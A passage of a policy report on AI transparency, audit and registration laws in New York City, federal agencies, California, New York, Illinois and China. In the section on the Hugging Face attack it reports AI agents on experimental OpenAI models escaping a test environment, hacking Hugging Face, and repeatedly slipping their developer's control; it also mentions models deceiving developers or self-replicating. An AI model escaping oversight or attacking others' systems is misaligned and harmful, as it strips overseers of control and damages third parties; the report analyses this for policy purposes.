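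DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because the agency had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints.

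WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded the agency's budget and staff in 2026, and that it now has a research division for complicated, data-heavy investigations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) says Levine's strategy for AI is to enforce existing laws.

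A larger agency could catch more employers that failed to publish a required audit. But Local Law 144 as passed would still give it no grounds to stop an employer from using a tool with a poor impact ratio.

### The federal government's inventories of its own AI

Governments have had similar trouble reporting their own use of AI. An earlier New York City task force broke up largely because its members could not agree on what counted as an automated decision. Guha and colleagues quote officials who feared that rules would cover "every calculator and Excel document". A separate audit by the Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report them (City & State, August 2026).

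The federal government's experience is better documented. In December 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which required most federal agencies to publish a yearly list of their uses of AI. It exempted the military, the intelligence agencies and independent regulators. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched for these lists in late 2022, several months after they were due. The order did not name the agencies it covered, so the researchers calculated results for several groups of agencies.

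| Group (agencies and sub-agencies counted separately) | Number in group | Number with published uses or an inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 52 | 24% |
| Those with more than 400 employees | 125 | 47 | 38% |
| Those already known to use AI | 49 | 26 | 53% |

The first two rows have the same problem as the New York study, since an agency with no list may have had no AI to report. The third row largely avoids this problem because it covers agencies already found to use AI. About thirty Stanford students had spent more than a year identifying them for a report that predated the order. If one of those agencies published nothing, it had very probably failed to comply with the order. The housing department published a statement that it had no relevant uses of AI, but the students had found at least one.

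Some published lists had important gaps. Customs and Border Protection checks people entering and leaving the country with a facial-recognition system called the Traveler Verification Service. The agency had written six privacy assessments of its face-scanning operations and built a public website about them, but the system was missing from its AI inventory. Guha and colleagues write that the agency at first refused to classify the system as AI. It was still missing in September 2023, but the Department of Homeland Security had added it by August 2024, after academics pointed out the omission. The academics could notice the omission only because the agency had described the system elsewhere.

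Congress later wrote the inventory requirement into law, and reporting has improved a great deal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 AI uses in the 2025 inventory, 69 per cent more than in 2024. Those uses came from 41 agencies, up from 21 two years earlier. Part of the increase in uses reflects better reporting. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

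The lists are still weakest on the systems that matter most. Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", which requires them to report how they test and monitor those uses. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of this information. The label depends on whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision, and agencies have much the same room to interpret that phrase as employers have with New York's definition. Agencies decided that 110 uses were not high-impact, although the rules presumed that they were. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

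Unlike Local Law 144, the federal rules specify what must happen to a system that falls short. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring certain high-impact uses up to minimum standards for managing risk or stop using them. FedScoop reports that several agencies revised their lists around the deadline, with some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label. The removals may have been justified, but they suggest that who decides what a rule covers matters more once the rule has consequences.

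### Missing information and unusable information

Local Law 144 failed in two ways that need different remedies. Much of the information the law was meant to produce may never have been published, and readers could do little with what was published.

The law could do more to get audits published. Wright and colleagues suggest that it should cover any program that turns an applicant's data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also suggest requiring employers to send audits to a single public repository in a standard format. Outsiders could see who had filed, and inspectors would have fewer excuses from employers to consider. Giving employers that publish audits some protection from lawsuits might also help, but it would remove one of the few pressures on them to fix a biased tool.

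None of this would help an applicant decide what to do. Suppose a woman finds an audit that gives women an impact ratio of 0.7. The audits that Wright and colleagues read did not include enough explanation for her to interpret that number, and the law does not require even a note that a lower ratio is worse. If she works it out, she still doesn't know whether the company's human recruiters are fairer, because nobody audits them. She can ask for another process, which the company may refuse, or give up on the job, in which case the company goes on scoring everyone else with the same tool.

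Wright and colleagues therefore suggest a minimum impact ratio, even if the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. But a minimum would give an employer with bad results a stronger reason to hide them or to claim that it falls outside the law. The minimum would work only if DCWP could find the employers that had not published their results.

The law may still have done some good without informing many applicants. One employer told the researchers that, to comply, it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure what their software does and consider whether they need it. Nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because the recruiters who replace a tool may be more or less biased than the tool was.

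### How far the lesson applies to frontier developers

Null compliance is mostly a problem of not knowing whom the law covers, which is much easier to establish for frontier AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they advertise them. A regulator could keep a list of these companies and send staff to each one, whereas DCWP would have to ask every employer in a city of more than eight million people how its recruiters use their software. New York also regulates the companies that use the tools, which usually lease them and cannot inspect the vendor's data or code, while a frontier law can regulate the developer directly. The 5 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often frontier developers would ignore a disclosure law.

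However, knowing who a developer is does not reveal what it has found. A developer that withholds test results is more like the auditors' clients who paid for an audit and kept it private than the employers that had no audit. If its tests show that a model is dangerous, it has similar reasons to withhold the results, and outsiders cannot tell from its safety report which tests it left out. If the law lets the developer decide which risks are serious enough to report, a missing result could again mean either that there was nothing to report or that the developer broke the law.

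This kind of rule is also easier to apply to hiring. A tool that screens thousands of applicants soon produces enough data to calculate an impact ratio, and there is already a rough convention about which ratios are worrying. Tests for catastrophic risk don't have this much data to draw on, and there is no similar convention for judging their results.

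## State transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI failures that could kill many people or destroy a great deal of property. Like New York City's hiring law, they rely mainly on publication and reporting. No official in any of the three states can refuse to let a company release a model. This choice was deliberate in California and New York, where legislators had first passed stricter bills.

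### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

The California legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety plan. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, required a yearly outside audit, and given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

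SB 1047 would have let developers decide for themselves whether a model's risk was unreasonable. It was not a licensing law, because no official had to see the test results or approve the release. But the attorney general could have asked a court to block a release. If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

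Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment reports that other critics objected that a fixed compute threshold would go out of date.

This objection to the threshold is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why disclosure would be better. A year later Newsom signed a disclosure law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. One can say at most that a badly placed threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because a company covered by mistake has to write some documents but doesn't risk having its product blocked.

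### The California Report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would keep managing the risks of their own models, but would have to tell the public and the government enough for others to check their claims. The report also favoured incident reporting, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

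One of its arguments came from the history of tobacco and oil companies, which knew their products were harmful long before the public did. That is a good argument for disclosure when a company already knows about a danger, but it is weaker when the company does not know, as with Massengill's elixir.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the law left out two features of earlier proposals, a "kill switch" and outside audits.

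California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. It places most duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

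| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it every year, and publish changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, though only large ones must include risk assessments | Before or at the same time as release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule |
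| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

In the framework, the company must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects the model from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It can redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must say in general terms what it removed and why. The reports on internal use and incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the attorney general can sue for breaches by a large developer, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

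A $1 million fine equals less than 18 hours of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to deter a developer that expects to gain much from an early release, although bad publicity might.

In the earlier example, a company's testers find in May that its model gives real help towards a biological weapon. Under SB 53, whether the company may release the model depends first on its own framework. If the company has promised to withhold such a model until it has working safeguards, releasing it without them would be a violation. If it has promised only that senior managers will weigh the risks against the benefits, they can do so and release the model in June.

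The company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment, but it could wait until the day of release. The duty covers assessments that the company makes under its own framework, so if the framework calls for few tests, the company will have little to disclose. Even if the attorney general learned of the finding in May, SB 53 would not empower the state to stop the release.

### New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on risky releases

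New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original text went further than SB 53 by prohibiting large developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like SB 1047, it did not require developers to get permission before a release, but it would have made some releases illegal regardless of the developer's own policy.

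Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that legislators rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's complaint that the bill's duties were broad and not specific enough. Her complaint has some force, because without an agreed measure of catastrophic risk, a developer could not be sure beforehand which releases were legal.

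Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced much of the text with language from California's SB 53 and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as closely tracking SB 53, with a few important differences.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes New York's law, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Large developers also pay assessments to fund the state's oversight. The final Act does not require outside audits or include whistleblower protections. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the legislature first approved.

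The Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, and gives the department broad power to write rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state's attorney general can also enforce some of the duties. An office with its own staff and funding could assess safety reports much better than the general public can, but companies will still be free to release the models described in them. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

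### Illinois adds outside audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act follows California and New York on safety frameworks and reporting, but it also makes large developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), which no other state requires.

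The audits could show whether companies keep their promises. An auditor could check, for example, whether a company had run every test it promised in its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check companies' promises, so its attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

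But the auditor judges the company against its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A company with undemanding standards could pass every year. The company also chooses and hires its auditor, so it may prefer one that is easy to satisfy.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Evidence on how the audits work will therefore not be available until 2028 at the earliest.

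| Law | Illegal to release a model with unreasonable risk? | Yearly outside audit? | Can an official refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | No, but the attorney general could ask a court to block it |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | No | No |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |

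### The case for starting with disclosure

John Bailey defends the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and says it holds developers to their safety commitments.

Recent history gives some support to the point about speed. If California had written a detailed list of tests in 2024, when most people knew AI as chatbots, the list would probably have included little about swarms of AI agents breaking into other companies' servers. Under SB 53, a developer can add a new danger to its framework as soon as it recognises one.

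Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, make a related argument about evidence. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law lets them do something now and learn what a stricter law should say. (Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 California Report and worked on this one, has since joined Anthropic.)

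This is a good argument for beginning with disclosure, but it doesn't show that disclosure is enough. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California should go beyond SB 53 by strengthening outside evaluation, making sure the government hears about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. They also expect many governments to want confidence that a model has passed suitable safety tests before allowing its release, which would require something closer to approval.

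The argument also depends on how quickly legislators can act on what they learn. Developers release major new models every few months, but SB 53 took a year to pass after the veto, and Illinois's audits will start about eighteen months after the governor signed the law.

### A weak framework that the company follows

The main objection to SB 53 is that a company can lawfully publish a weak framework and follow it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, says "it's totally up to" the companies to choose the rules in their frameworks. This is slightly too strong, because the statute lists subjects that every framework must cover. But it doesn't set a minimum level of safety for any of them.

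Making promises legally binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to ten specific tests before every release, and another commits to "appropriate testing". If both run the same eight tests, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. The Clery Act penalises conscientious colleges in a similar way.

Something like this may have happened to OpenAI. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which says the company will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier calls for particular safeguards.

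Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies and that the framework explains how its safety practices fit particular legal requirements.

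OpenAI did assess the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project says that policy has no category for loss of control, so the missing assessments concern a danger OpenAI itself had been warning about. If the allegation is right, OpenAI's legal mistake was to promise the tiers, since a vaguer document would have given the Midas Project much less to complain about.

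The episode also gives some support to disclosure. OpenAI's promises and reports were both public, so a small nonprofit could compare them. No one could do the same for most employers in New York City. But neither the nonprofit nor the state could do much about the release. Under its older policy, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyberattacks, "critical", which meant that the model could carry out advanced attacks on its own. OpenAI still decided whether its safeguards were good enough to release the model, and SB 53 did not require anyone else to agree.

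### How much developers disclosed before the law

The best independent measure of how much AI developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they make public about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether developers have published more since then.

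Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the thirteen companies in its index scored 40 on average, down from 58 the year before. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 and shared nothing about their models' risks or how they reduced them. Each company's openness depended mostly on how much it chose to value transparency. These results suggest that voluntary disclosure was not becoming more complete, which weakens the argument that a law was unnecessary.

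The next edition will be a better but still imperfect test of SB 53, because the index also covers training data and environmental impact, which the law mostly does not address. A company could comply fully and still score badly. It could also improve its score by publishing more about its electricity use, without disclosing more about catastrophic risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

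Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident seems to explain why. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in to a company's servers that injures nobody can fall outside both categories.

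SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours of learning about it.

The reporting rule matters because near misses are the best warning of a catastrophe that officials are likely to get. A law that mostly covers incidents causing death or injury will miss many of them. It is also hard to know how well the rule works for the incidents it does cover, because developers' reports are confidential and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

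OpenAI itself announced the attack on 21 July. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta sued the company in November.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without enough monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and of answering subpoenas largely with blog posts and other public material. OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent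 reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI lab had identified the same problem (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which allow a judge to order a company to change its practices. SB 53 provides only for fines. A few days earlier, four nonprofits had also used the unfair competition law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They could not have sued under SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

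So California can try to make a developer stop, but it has to persuade a court, and it filed its case almost four months after the attack. That might be soon enough to prevent the next incident of this kind, but it would be too late for a model that could do irreversible harm in its first week.

The attack is weaker evidence for licensing than it may seem. The models were experimental and OpenAI had not released them, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have applied. Requiring permission before training, as Salvador proposes, or inspecting how companies test their models might have helped. SB 53 partly covers the period before release, through the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to the state. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and OpenAI apparently didn't know that its agents had escaped.

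### California moves towards mandatory standards

Events in 2026 persuaded some of the people responsible for SB 53, and some of those subject to it, that the law needed strengthening. Newsom had already said that it "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. In August OpenAI asked California to amend the law to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

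In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These plans may have no effect if Congress overrides state AI laws.

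Mandatory standards would answer the objection about weak frameworks, provided that someone can write good standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes that the government set binding standards for what counts as an adequate framework and update them on a fixed cycle. The government would also accredit outside verifiers and assign them to companies, so that developers could not pick the most lenient. None of the three states' transparency laws allows officials to act before a court has ruled, but under this proposal they could issue emergency orders, subject to prompt court review. Companies would still not need permission for ordinary releases.

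## Registers of AI models in China and in American proposals

California already requires developers to send the state some information privately, including incident reports and summaries of internal risks. A register would also give officials a list of who has built the most capable models and what the builders know about each one. China has registers of AI services, and several American researchers have proposed one for frontier models.

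A company can tell a government office things it would not publish, such as how it trained a model or exactly how a model helped a tester plan a weapon. Confidential filing should also reduce the problem that the Clery Act creates for colleges, since a developer that tests more and finds more does not look worse to its customers. But if the office overlooks something in a confidential filing, nobody else can catch it. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its releases only because both were public.

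A register also helps officials connect incident reports. If a bank and a hospital report similar failures in products with different brand names, but both products run on the same registered model, an official can link the reports and look up who is responsible for that model. For this reason, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) suggest linking a register to compulsory incident reporting in *AI Model Registries*.

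### What developers would file

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers register any model at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Developers would confidentially describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not hand over the model. A secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register.

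The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who worked on all the American proposals described here, later explained the choice of threshold in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). She argues that it marks the point where the state can no longer see what is going on, which may not be where the danger begins. Researchers can buy a car and crash it to test its safety, but they cannot afford to rebuild a frontier model. Leading scientists disagree about whether AI could be catastrophic, and officials have little evidence of their own to judge by. Legislators could agree to a register without settling that dispute, and disclosure appeals partly for the same reason.

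McKernon and colleagues worked out a more detailed design. As an example, they suggest registering a model if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens, which are words or pieces of words;
- it uses at least 10^12 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time when running;
- its developer used at least 10^23 operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has been shown to make such work easier.

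The last condition would cover some specialised models that a single high threshold would miss. All four numbers would need regular revision as training gets cheaper.

The developer would file an entry before releasing the model to the public and check the entry twice a year. The entry would name a legally responsible company and cover the model's size, training data, computation, security, intended uses and monitoring after release. It would also include the results of any safety tests the developer had run.

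Similar models could share one entry in the register as a "family". A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the best existing member by some margin, such as 20 per cent more training computation or a 20 per cent better score on a test of a dangerous ability. An approval agency also has to decide which updates count as new products, but a mistake matters less under registration because a minor update does not have to wait for an official's decision.

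Neither design would require developers to run particular tests. McKernon and colleagues left out safety standards and licensing because they considered AI testing too immature. This keeps the burden on developers low, but those that do little testing will have few results to file, as under California's SB 53.

### Customers who must check the register

Hadfield and colleagues propose making it illegal to release or use an unregistered model above the threshold. A business would have to check that its AI supplier had registered, much as American employers have to check that new staff may legally work. Foreign developers would have to register if they wanted American customers, and the government would not have to find every offender itself.

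McKernon and colleagues propose publishing the names and identification numbers of registered models so that people can check registration, while keeping most other details confidential. They also recommend fining developers that fail to register, preferably in proportion to turnover. They expect the customer's duty to work best between businesses and do not think it worth prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot.

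Customers usually don't know how much computation a developer used, so a bank may not be able to tell whether a model is missing from the register because it is too small to qualify or because the developer has broken the law. Wright and colleagues found the same ambiguity with New York City's hiring law. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is registered or exempt. That should work with reputable suppliers, but a dishonest one could give a false guarantee.

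Hadfield would use the same checks as an "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous ability that its rivals had not yet tested for, officials could suspend the registration of the models at risk. Customers' software might check a model's status every time it used the model, so a suspension could take effect quickly. Like a recall, a suspension would be much less effective against copies that companies had already downloaded.

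A register that lets officials suspend models does more than provide information, because an official could in effect veto a model by suspending it as soon as the developer files. Legislators would have to decide how much risk justifies a suspension, which is the question that makes licensing difficult.

### Registering AI agents

Hadfield also proposes a register of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. The register would help people find out whom to sue over an agent's actions. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested testing whether an agent could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Such an agent might order stock, hire people and sign contracts. If it failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would need to know who was legally responsible and where to send the court papers.

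Companies already have to register a name and address so that people can sue them. Hadfield proposes a similar register for AI agents, which would give each one a public, traceable identity linked to a person or business. If the law eventually let agents own property and make contracts themselves, the register would also record their assets and legal obligations. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, and the state could revoke the registration of any agent that broke the rules.

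This scheme would help most with agents that trade openly and need others to deal with them. An agent that breaks into a server does not have to show its registration, so the scheme would probably have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face.

### The federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had something like a register under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order set a main threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

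Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training, how they protected it from attack, who owned the model's weights, and the results of relevant "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Hadfield notes that the order covered testing whether a model could help with biological weapons or replicate itself, but did not specify which tests to run. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months.

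The duty had little time to produce anything useful. McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that no existing model had crossed the main threshold. President Trump revoked the order four months later, but a register created by Congress would be harder to abolish.

Unlike the proposed registers, the order also covered models still in training. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could escape or be stolen before release, but they think earlier registration would burden developers too much and produce less reliable information. A register that lists models only once they are publicly released might not have included the experimental OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face.

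### China's two kinds of filing

China began with a simple registration rule. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file basic facts and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They have ten working days after starting the service to file, so filing cannot be a condition of launch.

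In July 2023 China issued rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The rules refer to the earlier filing system and also require a security assessment. The written requirements changed little, but regulators created a second, much stricter procedure for AI services offered to the public. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed this procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

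| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| When | Within ten working days after the service starts | Before the public can use it |
| What the company provides | Basic facts and a self-assessment | A safety self-assessment, user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts |
| How officials review it | Largely as a formality | By testing the model, sometimes repeatedly |

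A company usually completes the ordinary algorithm filing first. It then tests its model, prepares the documents and gives the CAC's provincial office test accounts. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company retrains it and the officials test it again. Once they are satisfied, the service goes on a public list. The lawyers disagreed about some details, including whether every provincial office did its own testing, and said the procedure kept changing.

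An app that only calls a model already on the list goes through a simpler registration with the local office. Apps must also display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. This gives users some of the information that Hadfield wants American customers to check.

### Whether a Chinese filing is permission to launch

Scholars have disagreed about whether the system is one of registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported lawyers' view that many companies only had to register their security assessments and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan thought regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by refusing to accept filings until they were satisfied with the model.

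Sheehan's description fits the later evidence better, at least for services aimed at the public. In 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign phone makers would have a simple "approval process" if they used Chinese models that had already been approved (MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China*). Apple later switched on its AI features in China by mistake, before it had permission, and soon withdrew them. A Shanghai lawyer said the company had risked administrative penalties (The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*).

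Apple completed its filing on 8 July 2026. *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026), a report on the state news site China.org.cn, confirms that companies must apply before a service reaches the public. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) treated the filing as regulatory approval. Apple had taken the easier route the official had described by arranging to use models from Chinese companies, including Alibaba's Qwen.

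The number of services has grown quickly despite the requirement. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and another 955 apps or functions had completed the simpler registration, according to the latest official notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November. The CAC added 133 services to the main list in September and October, or about two a day.

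These figures show that a state can require permission for many AI services without stopping the industry, but not how much of a burden the requirement is, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. Companies do not formally fail, so they can keep changing their models and trying again, perhaps for a long time, or give up without appearing in any statistics.

### What the Chinese tests look for

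*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. It describes the tests that companies should run and lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", a category that includes subversion and separatism but also terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest include copyright, privacy, defamation and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

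Companies prepare at least 2,000 questions to check whether the model's answers contain any of these risks, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. Another 500 questions cover things the model should refuse to answer. A further 500 check that it does not refuse too much, and include ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture. Companies must update the questions every month.

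At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Companies run these tests themselves, and officials also run their own. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explanation of the 2024 draft, Bit Wise reports that provincial regulators often demanded higher scores than the draft required. The draft did not require testers to try to trick the model into giving a forbidden answer.

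None of the 31 risks specifically concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An earlier technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), did tell companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test for these dangers, and the draft national standard dropped the passage.

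Officials might still object to instructions for making a weapon, since the list includes threats to national security and people's health. But a pass mark of 90 per cent is badly suited to catastrophic risk. A model can pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers are unacceptable. That may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but a single good set of instructions for a biological weapon could cause a disaster.

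Forbidden political content is also much easier to recognise than real help to an attacker, because an official who knows the censorship rules can read the model's answer and judge it. China's system therefore shows that a government can run a licensing system, but it does not resolve the objection that nobody has adequate tests for catastrophic risk. If better tests existed, Chinese regulators could run at least some of them through the accounts they already receive before launch.

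### Clinical trials and dangerous pathogens

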